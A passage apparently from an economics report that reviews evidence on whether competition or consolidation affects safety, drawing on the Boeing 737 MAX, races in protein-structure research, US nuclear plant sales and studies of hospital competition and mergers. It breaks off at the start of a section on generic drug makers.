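The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people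 on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit, known as a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. NTSB investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

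The door plug failed because of a factory mistake, more than six years after the MAX entered service, so the race to launch the aircraft does not directly explain the failure. Pressure to deliver aircraft quickly is a more plausible explanation. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned that this pressure was affecting quality and said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Boeing then increased production.

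### Did rivalry rush Boeing, or did the duopoly protect it?

The timing strongly suggests that Airbus pushed Boeing into updating the 737. Boeing dropped its preferred plan within months of learning that it might lose American's business. But Boeing's efforts to avoid simulator training had more to do with price than time. Haste to launch also can't explain Boeing's conduct after certification. In August 2017, Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, and did not tell airlines about the fault until after the first crash.

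Another reading is that Boeing could be careless without losing many customers, because airlines had few alternatives. An airline that lost trust in Boeing could turn only to Airbus, and might have to wait years for aircraft and retrain its pilots. Southwest had firm orders and options for 391 MAX aircraft in January 2017, and still had 361 in October 2019, seven months after the grounding. Investors do not seem to have expected the first crash to drive customers away, since Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before it to $440 shortly before the second.

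But the duopoly didn't protect Boeing from heavy losses. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per MAX, so the loss equalled the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft. The duopoly could explain Boeing's choices only if managers expected a much smaller loss or thought a crash very unlikely.

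Both readings could be partly right. American could compare the two aircraft's fuel consumption and threaten to switch, but it couldn't easily see that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The two makers may have competed hard on fuel, delivery dates and training costs, but much less on safety features that airlines couldn't easily check.

A single case can't show which mattered more, because there were two makers throughout. A third would have given airlines another alternative, but it would also have given Boeing another rival to beat. Poor management and weak oversight could also explain much of what happened:

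- **Money.** From 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of a new airliner. Unlike the small airlines in Rose's study, it had plenty of money to spend on safety.
- **Company culture.** Former employees told the committee that financial goals gradually displaced engineering after Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. If they are right, a merger may have contributed to the problem.
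- **An earlier aircraft.** Boeing's 787 was a completely new design, yet regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires. The NTSB found weak FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions there too.
- **Airbus.** Airbus was in the same race and also put new engines on an old design, but by 2020 the A320neo had not had a comparable disaster.

Writers on AI have cited the Boeing 737 MAX both as a warning about rushing and as a reason to expect companies to be careful, and the case is compatible with either view.

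### Measuring a race in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) compared thousands of these projects, about 7 percent of which ended in a race between teams. It found that beaten teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

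The main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. For each one, Hill and Stein measured four things:

- **Potential** is how many citations a structure could be expected to attract, based on what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it.
- **Competition** is whether a second team had already submitted the same structure when the first team's version became public.
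- **Time** runs from the day the team collected its X-ray data to the day it uploaded the structure. It leaves out the often slow work of growing the crystals.
- **Quality** combines three technical scores, including how sharp the data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. The archive calculates or checks the scores, so authors can't inflate them.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Outside the publicly funded groups described below, high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6 percent. Teams finished these structures about two and a half months, or 11 percent, sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

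Controlling for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the difficulty of working on important proteins doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. The same lead scientist also produced worse structures when the potential was higher, which means careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't be the whole explanation.

The best evidence comes from publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to map many different proteins. They have less reason to race, and published 19 percent of their structures in papers, compared with 83 percent for other teams. Any extra difficulty in mapping important proteins should affect both groups, so Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences to separate it from the effect of racing. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how high-potential structures differed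 from low-potential ones in each group.

| | Ordinary teams | Structural-genomics groups | Difference due to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months less |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 lower |

If quality scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.39 would move an average structure down to about the 35th percentile. The effect could be larger, because structural-genomics groups may race a little too. But the calculation assumes that potential is related to difficulty in the same way for both groups, which may not be quite true because the structural-genomics groups tended to choose simpler and less studied proteins.

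Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Scientists said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when there was more competition. The random assignment rules out differences in project difficulty as the cause, though people may not act as they say they would.

This is much better evidence about racing than the Boeing 737 MAX. It covers thousands of projects instead of one, measures quality directly rather than inferring it from rare disasters, and includes scientists who do similar work but have less to gain from being first.

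But a poor protein structure does less harm than a plane crash and is easier to fix. About 35 percent of the ordinary teams' structures were too blurry to meet a proposed standard for designing drugs, though later teams recovered most of the quality lost to racing. This usually took a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. A firm whose mistakes kill people has more reason to be careful, but it can't undo the harm by trying again.

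The study also measures the threat of being beaten rather than the number of competitors. Its model has only two scientists, and one possible rival is enough to make a team hurry. A merger that leaves a single firm would end the race, but one that reduces five firms to two might not slow it. Each remaining firm may have a better chance of winning, but also more to lose by coming second.

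## Did selling US nuclear plants to large competitive operators make them less safe?

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every nuclear power reactor in the United States. By the end of 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors had passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices and often ran several plants. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. Minor failures don't seem to have become more common after the sales and may have become rarer, but this is weak evidence about the chance of a severe accident.

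### What the sales changed

Under the old system, a regulator let each utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a return on its investment. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive plants instead, and its customers paid the difference. Regulators could refuse to let utilities charge customers for the cost of bad management, but they seldom did, partly because they found bad management hard to distinguish from bad luck.

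A company that sells power at market prices bears the loss itself when a reactor is off. Its costs hardly fall, because the staff stay on the payroll and uranium fuel is cheap. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in a draft of *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, calculated that a typical plant with two reactors loses about $120,000 of revenue for every hour it is idle. Running for 85 percent of the year instead of 80 percent would bring in another $52 million a year.

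The sales also put more reactors under each operator. The average reactor's operator ran fewer than three others in the mid-1990s and more than six by 2009, when the three largest companies (Entergy, Exelon and NextEra) operated about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. But customers didn't necessarily have fewer suppliers, because reactors compete with coal and gas plants, and the reforms exposed many reactors to competition for the first time. The sales are therefore evidence about how freer prices and larger fleets affect safety, but not about the effect of having fewer rivals.

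### More electricity from the same reactors

The published study, Davis and Wolfram (2012), found that deregulation and consolidation went with a 10 percent rise in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. The 2011 draft explains how they reached a similar estimate. For each month from 1970 to 2009, they measured a reactor's output as a percentage of what its original design could produce without stopping. Their model was roughly

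output = reactor effect + month effect + age effect + b × sold

where "sold" is 1 after a reactor's sale and 0 otherwise. The reactor effect removes lasting differences between reactors, and the month effect removes changes that affected the whole industry. The estimate of b was about 10 percentage points.

A utility might have sold the reactors that were easiest to improve, which would make the new owners look better than they were. But deregulation was mostly a state decision, and in all but one state, utilities sold either every reactor or none. When Davis and Wolfram left out the Northeast, where more than half of the sold reactors were, the estimate barely changed.

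Davis and Wolfram could partly separate the effect of consolidation from that of deregulation because some utilities merged without moving their reactors into competitive markets. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with a rise in output of 0.48 percentage points. At that rate, a reactor whose operator went from running three other reactors to seven would gain about 2 points. The estimate was not statistically significant in the main sample, but it was larger and significant among reactors that utilities never sold. They concluded that consolidation helped but explained very little of the total gain.

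A large operator can employ its own specialists for refuelling, which a reactor needs only about every eighteen months. It can also spread good practice among its plants. At FirstEnergy, which brought three nuclear plants together, plant operators held a conference call every morning to discuss potential problems, and managers travelled from plant to plant. A mistaken practice could spread the same way.

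*Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) repeated the analysis of output with more years of data and again found a substantial gain.

### Four measures of safety

A reactor can run for more of the year because its owner maintains it better or because its owner puts off maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore used difference-in-differences to compare safety at the reactors that utilities sold with safety at those they kept. Writing about the study for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports that all four of these measures fell after the sales:

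| Measure | What it counts | Other reasons it could fall |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction | Operators keep running when they should stop |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | Chance, because fires are rare |
| Escalated enforcement | Regulators' actions over more serious violations | Fewer or more lenient inspections |
| Radiation exposure | Doses that workers receive | Less maintenance work |

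The model also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology. Hausman calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent, but several versions of the model gave similar results. Because the sold plants also produced more electricity, unsafe events fell even further per unit of electricity.

Davis and Wolfram looked at scrams, which are sudden automatic shutdowns. Scrams put great stress on equipment and usually follow an equipment failure or an operator's mistake. US reactors had 831 of them from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. The draft estimates that a sale reduced scrams by about 30 percent, with a p-value of 0.09. This implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 65 percent fewer scrams to 5 percent more, which is stronger evidence against a large increase than for a decrease. In the raw figures, scrams fell steadily at both sold and unsold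 reactors, with little sign of divergence.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the finding on initiating events. After they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, the effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. It wasn't significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019).

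It isn't surprising that two years of data could change the result. If both groups had 0.73 events per reactor per year and researchers observed them for five years before and after the sales, the 48 sold reactors would have about 175 events in each period and the other 55 about 200. Assuming the counts follow a Poisson distribution, events at the sold reactors would have to fall by about 25 percent, or rise by 33 percent, relative to the others for the change to be statistically significant. A real change of 15 percent in either direction would usually go undetected.

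A large rise in minor failures is therefore unlikely, but the improvement Hausman found is uncertain. The two studies aren't fully independent evidence, because initiating events and scrams overlap.

### Why the cost of a shutdown can encourage safety

Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an unsafe event could force them to shut down a very profitable plant. Regulated utilities could recover much of the cost from their customers, so they had less to lose.

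Suppose electricity from a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells for $60 per megawatt-hour and the fuel to generate it costs $7. Each day offline then costs the owner about $1.3 million, and a 60-day shutdown costs about $76 million. A $4 million repair that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points saves the owner about $7.6 million on average, so it is worth doing even if the owner cares only about profit.

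But suppose the same repair requires five days offline. The owner loses another $6.4 million of income, bringing the total cost to $10.4 million, and has reason to wait until the next planned outage. The cost of a shutdown thus encourages operators to take precautions they can carry out while the reactor runs, but discourages those that require stopping it.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster after such a delay. In 2001 the NRC wanted certain reactors inspected for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to keep Davis-Besse running until a later outage, and the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the decision to wait was strongly influenced by a desire to limit FirstEnergy's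 losses. The plant still belonged to a utility, so the case isn't evidence that the new owners of other plants were careless, but those owners had at least as much reason to avoid a shutdown.

Entergy, one of the main buyers, had evidence that safety was profitable, though it also had an interest in that conclusion. According to ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry*, Entergy compared all US plants from 1997 to 1999 and found that those with fewer violations ran closer to full capacity and had lower operating costs. But good management could explain all three results, so the comparison doesn't show that a plant would earn more by spending more on safety.

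The incentive also depends on the price of electricity. If the price fell from $60 to $30, a day offline would cost the owner in the example about $550,000 instead of $1.3 million. Hausman warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip some repairs, because there would be little future profit to protect. Most of the years after the first sales were profitable for nuclear plants, so the studies contain little evidence about such owners.

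### The cap on liability

An owner who fears losing a reactor has reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to protect people outside the plant if one happens. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The owner has private insurance, and the owners of all US reactors share the cost of larger damage, up to about $16 billion in total. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

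Insurance premiums add only a weak incentive to operate safely. When private cover was $160 million, the average premium was about $800,000 a year, and insurers could lower it by 20 percent or raise it by 30 percent to reflect a reactor's safety. The difference between the best and worst rating was $400,000 a year, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in less than seven hours at $60 per megawatt-hour.

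The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* argues that the liability cap distorts owners' spending. After the Fukushima disaster, US owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators that could keep a reactor cool in an emergency, but nothing on filters that would reduce the harm after a meltdown. This is partly because the NRC ordered plants to prepare for such emergencies but did not require filters.

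Hausman concludes that limited liability makes strict safety regulation necessary. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, objects that federal standards have led to costly overdesign and proposes market alternatives. It notes that Congress has extended the liability limits seven times. But even without those limits, plant owners couldn't pay more in damages than they had, so they would still have too little reason to prevent the largest accidents.

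### What happened at Northeast Utilities

Pressure to cut costs can begin before a plant is sold. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2004), Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue that Northeast Utilities held down spending on its nuclear plants as it prepared for a competitive market. By the spring of 1996, all three reactors at its Millstone plant in Connecticut had stopped running. The NRC would not let them restart until the company showed that it had fixed long-standing problems. One never reopened, and Dominion bought the other two in 2001.

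This account complicates any comparison of plants before and after their sale. Northeast Utilities was still a regulated utility when Millstone failed, so such a comparison blames the failures on the old system and can credit the new one with the plant's recovery. But if MacAvoy and Rosenthal are right, the prospect of competition caused some of the bad years before the sales, and those years made the sales look successful by comparison.

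The problem could extend beyond Millstone. According to Davis and Wolfram, ten reactors had outages of more than a year between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. When Davis and Wolfram excluded these outages, the estimated gain in output shrank but remained large. This check does not cover safety. Safety might also have improved after 1998 regardless of who owned the plants, because the outages followed tougher inspections.

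Millstone also shows the limits of Hausman's explanation, since fear of a shutdown protects the public only if managers recognise the danger in time. A long shutdown was extremely expensive for Northeast Utilities, yet the risk of one didn't prevent the decline.

### How much depended on the regulator?

Throughout the period, the NRC could shut down an unsafe plant, whoever owned it. It had monitored plants more strictly since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, this led to multi-year shutdowns in the late 1980s. The industry also had its own inspection body. Hausman's explanation depends on a strong regulator, because without one, an owner could keep an unsafe reactor running and lose no income unless it broke down.

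A study for the NRC examined safety after deregulation in US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power. It concluded that deregulation can be compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also helps productivity, but that regulators can't take safety for granted. According to a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the NRC's staff and budget had shrunk by roughly 20 percent in seven years.

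Critics doubt that the regulator was strong enough. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, reviews 50 years of debate about reactor safety and blames badly organised regulation and continuing problems at plants. After Fukushima, Cooper called for a "new infrastructure of safety regulation", according to Vermont Law School. This criticism is compatible with Hausman's results, since sold plants could be as safe as the others even if all of them were less safe than they should be.

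### New owners and new rules up to 2026

Ownership has changed again since these studies. Exelon spun off its power plants as Constellation in 2022. In 2024 Vistra bought Energy Harbor, which owned four reactors, including Davis-Besse. Constellation bought Calpine, a large owner of gas plants, in January 2026.

The Calpine purchase added no reactors to Constellation's fleet, but it could weaken the company's incentive to keep its existing reactors running. When a reactor stops, the market price of electricity may rise, and the owner's gas plants then earn more. Suppose a shutdown costs a company $60,000 an hour in lost sales but raises the market price by $1 per megawatt-hour. If the company's other plants are selling 10,000 megawatts at the market price, they earn an extra $10,000 an hour, which offsets a sixth of the loss.

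The NRC is changing too. A 2024 law required it to regulate more efficiently, and a presidential order in May 2025 required it to rewrite its rules within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing decisions. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) gives some reason for concern about faster reviews. It found that reactors whose operating licences took 10 percent longer to review later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month. If that relationship were causal and still applied, halving the review time would raise the number of events by about a third. But those reviews took place decades ago, and a faster review today may leave out paperwork rather than useful checks.

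The safety data can't yet show whether any of these changes matter. The NRC precursor figures that Hunter reported end in 2024, so they cover only ten months of Vistra's ownership and nothing after the 2025 order. At the 1999 to 2009 scram rate, the four reactors Vistra acquired would have about three scrams a year. Even if their risk rose by half, there would be only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the increase from a year of data.

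The effect of the new rules will be even harder to measure, because they apply to every US plant at once and leave no comparison group. They could also change the data, because if the NRC inspects less, it will probably take fewer enforcement actions and find fewer precursors.

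## Are patients safer when hospitals compete?

Hospitals are easier to study than airlines or nuclear plants because deaths there are common enough to count. In the mid-2000s, a typical large English hospital admitted about 360 emergency heart attack patients a year, and 13 percent of those aged 55 or over died there within 28 days. Researchers can also adjust death rates for patients' age and illnesses, and governments have changed competition rules on known dates.

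When the government fixes the price of treatment, most studies find that patients are safer where hospitals have more rivals. When hospitals also compete on price, some studies find that patients are safer with more competition and others find that they are less safe.

Many of these studies count deaths after heart attacks. Ambulances usually take these patients to the nearest hospital, so a good hospital doesn't attract unusually sick ones. Survival also depends on staff and equipment that other patients need, which makes it a reasonable guide to a hospital's overall quality.

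### Heart attacks in the United States

An excellent hospital may attract most of the patients in its area, which makes its market look concentrated. A simple comparison could wrongly suggest that concentration saves lives. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, avoided this problem by predicting which hospital each patient would use, mainly from the distance to each one, and computing the HHI from those predictions. They then tested whether death rates changed in areas where the predicted HHI changed. Their data covered nearly all older Medicare patients outside rural areas who had a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994.

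From 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter. About a third of patients died within a year, so the relative difference was 4.4 percent. Treatment in the least competitive areas also cost about 8 percent more. In the 1980s, competition had raised costs, and its effect on deaths was less clear.

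A later Los Angeles study by Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) used a similar method and found the opposite for Medicare patients, who died more often where hospitals faced more competition. Gaynor and Town consider whether Medicare paid these hospitals less than treatment cost, which would have given them a reason to deter patients. They find this plausible for pneumonia but not for heart attacks, which hospitals generally treat at a profit.

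Unlike those two studies, Shen (2003) included the Medicare fee, and found that heart attack deaths fell when the fee rose. From 1990 to 1994, the effect was stronger at hospitals with at least five others within 15 miles. This supports the fixed-price theory more directly, because a larger margin on each patient should matter most to a hospital that can win patients from rivals.

### The English reform of 2006

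England's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, mostly in public hospitals. Until 2006, family doctors generally sent patients to a local hospital, and local health agencies negotiated prices and patient numbers with hospitals. From January 2006, doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. The government also set a national price for almost every treatment, so a hospital that attracted more patients earned more.

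Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals before and after this reform. It applied to the whole country at once, so no hospitals were unaffected. But a hospital with no rivals nearby had little to fear from patients' new freedom to choose, while one in London or Manchester could lose many of them. The study therefore used difference-in-differences to test whether death rates changed more where hospitals had more rivals. In simplified form, the model is

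log(death rate) = hospital effect + a × after + b × after × log(HHI)

where "after" is 0 in the financial year 2003 and 1 in 2007. The hospital effect removes lasting differences between hospitals, and a captures changes that affected all of them. If b is positive, hospitals in concentrated markets did worse after the reform relative to the others. The HHI is the one for 2003, computed from predicted patient numbers as in Kessler and McClellan's study. The model also adjusts for patients' age and sex.

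For heart attack deaths within 30 days, b was 0.29. If one hospital's HHI was 10 percent higher than another's, its death rate rose by about 2.9 percent relative to the other's (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 5.2 percent). The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) puts the gap in survival between hospitals facing the most and the least competition at 2.3 percentage points. On average, 6.9 percent of heart attack patients died. For deaths from all causes within 28 days, b was smaller, at 0.10, but more precisely estimated. Hospitals with more competition also had shorter stays and no significant increase in spending.

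The heart attack result is less certain than the one for all deaths. It covers only hospitals with at least 150 heart attack patients a year, which left 130 hospitals in 2003 and 121 in 2007. Calculating the HHI from actual rather than predicted patient numbers made the estimate slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The timing also needs explaining. Gaynor and colleagues estimated how the most concentrated quarter of hospitals fared each year compared with the rest. The table shows their results converted to percentages.

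| Financial year | Rise in relative heart attack death rate since 2003 | Rise in relative death rate from all causes since 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 percent (could be chance) | 2 percent (could be chance) |
| 2005 | 10 percent (could be chance) | 4 percent |
| 2006 | 14 percent (could be chance) | 4 percent |
| 2007 | 24 percent | 6 percent |

The gap in deaths from all causes was already significant in the year from April 2005 to March 2006, most of which came before patients had a choice. Hospitals may have acted early, since the government had announced its plans in 2002 and phased in fixed prices from 2003. Or hospitals with many rivals may already have been improving faster for another reason. In a 2011 draft, Gaynor and colleagues tested this second explanation by pretending the reform had happened between 2001 and 2003. They found no effect, which makes an older trend less likely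 but doesn't rule out one that began in 2004.

Patients responded to the reform. Hospitals with low death rates gained more planned admissions than hospitals with high ones, and their patients travelled further. Gaynor and Town describe a separate study of heart bypass surgery. After the reform, a hospital whose death rate rose by a fifth could expect to lose about 6 percent of its patients, more than it would have lost before the reform.

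*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), by Zack Cooper and three colleagues, also found that heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after 2006. It studied the same reform, so it checks the methods but doesn't show that the result would hold elsewhere.

### The dispute over the English studies

These findings were drawn into a political fight over a bill to extend competition in the NHS. The prime minister cited Cooper's study in support of the bill, and a group of public health researchers attacked the research in the Lancet. Three of them argued in *Bad science concerning NHS competition is being used* (Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener, 2012) that choice over hip and knee operations couldn't affect heart attack deaths. They quoted the government's own heart adviser, Roger Boyle, as saying that "patients can't choose where to have their heart attack". They also noted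 that fewer than half of patients remembered being offered a choice, and credited the fall in deaths to better prevention and new treatments.

Bloom, Cooper and colleagues replied to the Lancet article in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. They explained that they had studied heart attacks because those patients don't choose their hospital, so competition couldn't change which patients each hospital received. They argued that better management could improve care for all of a hospital's patients. They also cited one hospital's published plan to raise quality to gain market share, and pointed out that hospitals may improve because they fear losing patients, even if few leave.

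The reply answers the objection about choice well, but the objection about new treatments is more serious. A new treatment could explain the result if it reached big cities first, though not if it reached every hospital at the same time. Bloom and colleagues report that the estimated effect of competition grew when Gaynor's team controlled for the heart treatments each hospital provided. Cooper's team found no sign that hospitals in London or other urban areas had improved faster in general. These checks address the most obvious alternative explanations, but some other change in markets with many hospitals could still have contributed.

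A study by Bloom, Propper and others tested the management explanation. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so governments avoid it in constituencies where the vote is close. Some areas therefore have more hospitals for political reasons that have little to do with the quality of care. The researchers used these differences to estimate that one more rival nearby improved a hospital's management score by a third of a standard deviation and cut heart attack deaths by 10.7 percent. These estimates rely on a single year of data, and they would overstate the effect of competition if politicians also gave those hospitals better funding. The researchers argue that this is unlikely because the money went mainly to local health agencies rather than directly to hospitals.

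Pollock and colleagues also accused the other side of data dredging, which means running many tests and reporting only those that give the desired result. That charge fits poorly with earlier work by Propper, one of the researchers accused, which found that an older form of competition in the NHS increased deaths.

### When English hospitals competed on price

From 1991, English hospitals competed for contracts from local health agencies, which could negotiate price and quality. The government promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it from 1997. Burgess, Gossage and Propper (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals with and without nearby rivals in the two periods. Relative to the others, hospitals with rivals had higher heart attack death rates when the government promoted competition than when it discouraged it. According to Gaynor and Town, the harm over the whole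 period was about as large as the improvement from medical progress.

A simple model by Dorfman and Steiner (1954) shows how this could happen. A firm that chooses both its price and its quality will set

spending on quality as a share of price = ε_quality / ε_price

where ε_quality is the percentage of customers it gains by raising quality 1 percent, and ε_price the percentage it loses by raising its price 1 percent. If these are 0.5 and 2.5, the hospital spends 20 percent of its price on quality. If new rivals make buyers twice as sensitive to price but no more sensitive to quality, the share falls to 10 percent. The price falls too, so spending on quality drops by more than half.

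In the 1990s, buyers could compare prices but had very little information about quality. The 2006 reform removed price from the comparison. The two studies cover the same health service and the same cause of death, so the opposite results are good evidence for the theory. But the 2006 reform also let patients, rather than local agencies, choose the hospital, and it gave patients more information. Either change could have helped even if hospitals had still set their own prices.

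New Jersey's 1992 reform mainly changed hospital pricing. The state stopped regulating hospital prices, while neighbouring New York kept its rules. Volpp and colleagues (2003) found that heart attack deaths then rose in New Jersey relative to New York. They had no data showing that prices fell, so the link to price competition is an inference.

Other American studies show that hospitals can compete on price without harming patients. In Los Angeles, patients in private managed-care plans, which negotiate prices, died less often where hospitals had more rivals. A study of six conditions found the same pattern in California and New York but not in Wisconsin. The theory allows competition to either help or harm patients when hospitals negotiate their prices. That makes it hard to disprove without measuring how strongly buyers respond to price and quality, which few of these studies did.

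### Do richer hospitals have safer patients?

*Do Higher-Priced Hospitals Deliver Higher-Quality Care?* tested whether patients in the United States do better at hospitals that charge more, as they should if higher margins give firms a reason to keep up standards. Patients at much more expensive hospitals were 1 percentage point less likely to die, but this benefit appeared only in less concentrated markets. In concentrated markets, expensive hospitals raised spending without any detectable effect on deaths. High prices may therefore reflect good care where patients have alternatives, but elsewhere they may mainly reflect market power.

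Very low profits still seem dangerous. Encinosa and Bernard (2005) studied Florida hospitals from 1996 to 2000 and found more infections, surgical complications and other safety failures in the least profitable quarter of hospitals, most of which were losing money. Among the rest, higher profits made no significant difference. If low profits caused these failures, a merger that saves a hospital from steady losses could protect patients, but one that raises profits at an already profitable hospital probably wouldn't.

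### What happens after hospitals merge

US hospitals have merged often enough for researchers to study the effects directly. Equitable Growth's *Hospital consolidation and rising health care prices lead to job losses* reports more than 1,000 mergers among about 5,000 hospitals from 2002 to 2020.

Most of the studies in Gaynor and Town's review found no clear effect on deaths. Ho and Hamilton (2000) examined 130 mergers and found no change in deaths from heart attacks or strokes, though some mergers led to more readmissions and earlier discharge of newborns. Capps (2005) found 12 extra deaths per 1,000 heart attack and heart failure patients in the year after mergers in New York, but the effect disappeared with a different comparison group. Mutter and colleagues (2011) tested 25 measures of quality after 42 mergers and found that some improved, some worsened and many didn't change. With 25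 measures, one or two would usually look significant by chance.

Beaulieu and colleagues (2020) compared acquired US hospitals with hospitals that did not change owners. Patients at acquired hospitals reported somewhat worse experiences after the purchase, but rates of death and readmission did not change significantly.

A study could easily miss a small effect even with many patients. Suppose merging hospitals treat 10,000 heart attack patients before their mergers and 10,000 afterwards, and 13 percent normally die. Chance could move the death rate by almost a percentage point in either direction. If the mergers raised deaths by 4.4 percent, the difference that Kessler and McClellan found between areas, a study of this size would miss the increase about three times out of four.

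Many mergers also join hospitals in different cities, which leaves patients with as many choices as before. Mergers that greatly raise concentration in one local market are a better test, and the latest evidence shows worse results for them. In data from 1996 to 2022, prices and patient deaths rose after nearly 150 such US mergers, while employment and wages fell. The fall in wages suggests another way mergers could harm patients. Nurses with fewer potential employers have less power to demand higher wages, and a hospital that holds wages down may have too few staff. That would make care worse even if patients never considered going elsewhere.

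### Practice and larger volumes

Mergers could also make surgery safer by giving surgical teams more practice. Hospitals that perform an operation more often usually have lower death rates for it, but this could be because patients seek out the best hospitals. Two studies accounted for this by predicting how many operations each hospital would perform from how far away patients lived. Both found that higher volume itself reduced death rates.

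Gaynor, Seider and Vogt (2005) estimated that if California allowed heart bypass surgery only at hospitals that performed at least 200 of these operations a year, the death rate would fall from 2.5 to 2.05 percent, saving 118 lives.

But a merger provides more practice only if it concentrates surgery at fewer sites. If the new owner keeps both surgical units open, each may perform as many operations as before. Even moving a surgeon between them may not help much. Huckman and Pisano (2006) found that surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they did there, but not with the number they did elsewhere, perhaps because they depend on a familiar team. The same researchers who studied California simulated a real merger in Oakland and found that the gain in volume was too small to make up for higher prices.

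Competition can also send patients to better surgeons. After Pennsylvania removed limits on new heart surgery programmes, the best surgeons gained market share in areas where new programmes opened. Cutler and colleagues (2010) estimated that the value of the lives saved roughly equalled the cost of setting up the programmes.

### Patients whom hospitals don't compete for

Heart attack patients are usually profitable to treat, but people with dementia often need long and expensive care that a fixed fee may not cover. *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population* found that competition was associated with better care for heart attack patients but worse care for those with dementia. The fixed-price theory predicts this if hospitals lose money on dementia patients. Studies that count only heart attack deaths would miss this harm.

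Hospitals have even less financial reason to protect people who aren't their patients, because those people bring in no fees. A patient may go home with an antibiotic-resistant infection and pass it to relatives or neighbours, and the hospital will rarely pay for their treatment. The evidence on heart attacks is of little use for judging this kind of harm, because better cardiac care doesn't protect the people around the patient.

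The English research comes closest to measuring harm beyond a hospital's own patients in a test of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection that spreads in hospitals. In their draft, Gaynor and colleagues found no significant link between MRSA infections and market concentration after the reform. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 3 percent fewer infections to 1 percent more for each 10 percent rise in the HHI. The test counts infected patients but not the people they infect after leaving. Hospital deaths also happen mostly one at a time, so the studies can't show whether competition changes the chance of a single failure that harms thousands of people at once.

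## Does competition among drug makers lower manufacturing quality?

Buyers of generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, can compare prices but know little about quality. The agencies that paid English hospitals were similarly placed when those hospitals competed on price in the 1990s. American studies mostly find more serious quality problems where drug makers compete harder, though none cleanly separates the effect of the number of rivals from the effects of low prices, old factories and uneven inspection. Having few makers creates a different risk, because a medicine made in one or two factories can run out when one of them fails.

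### From patent to price war

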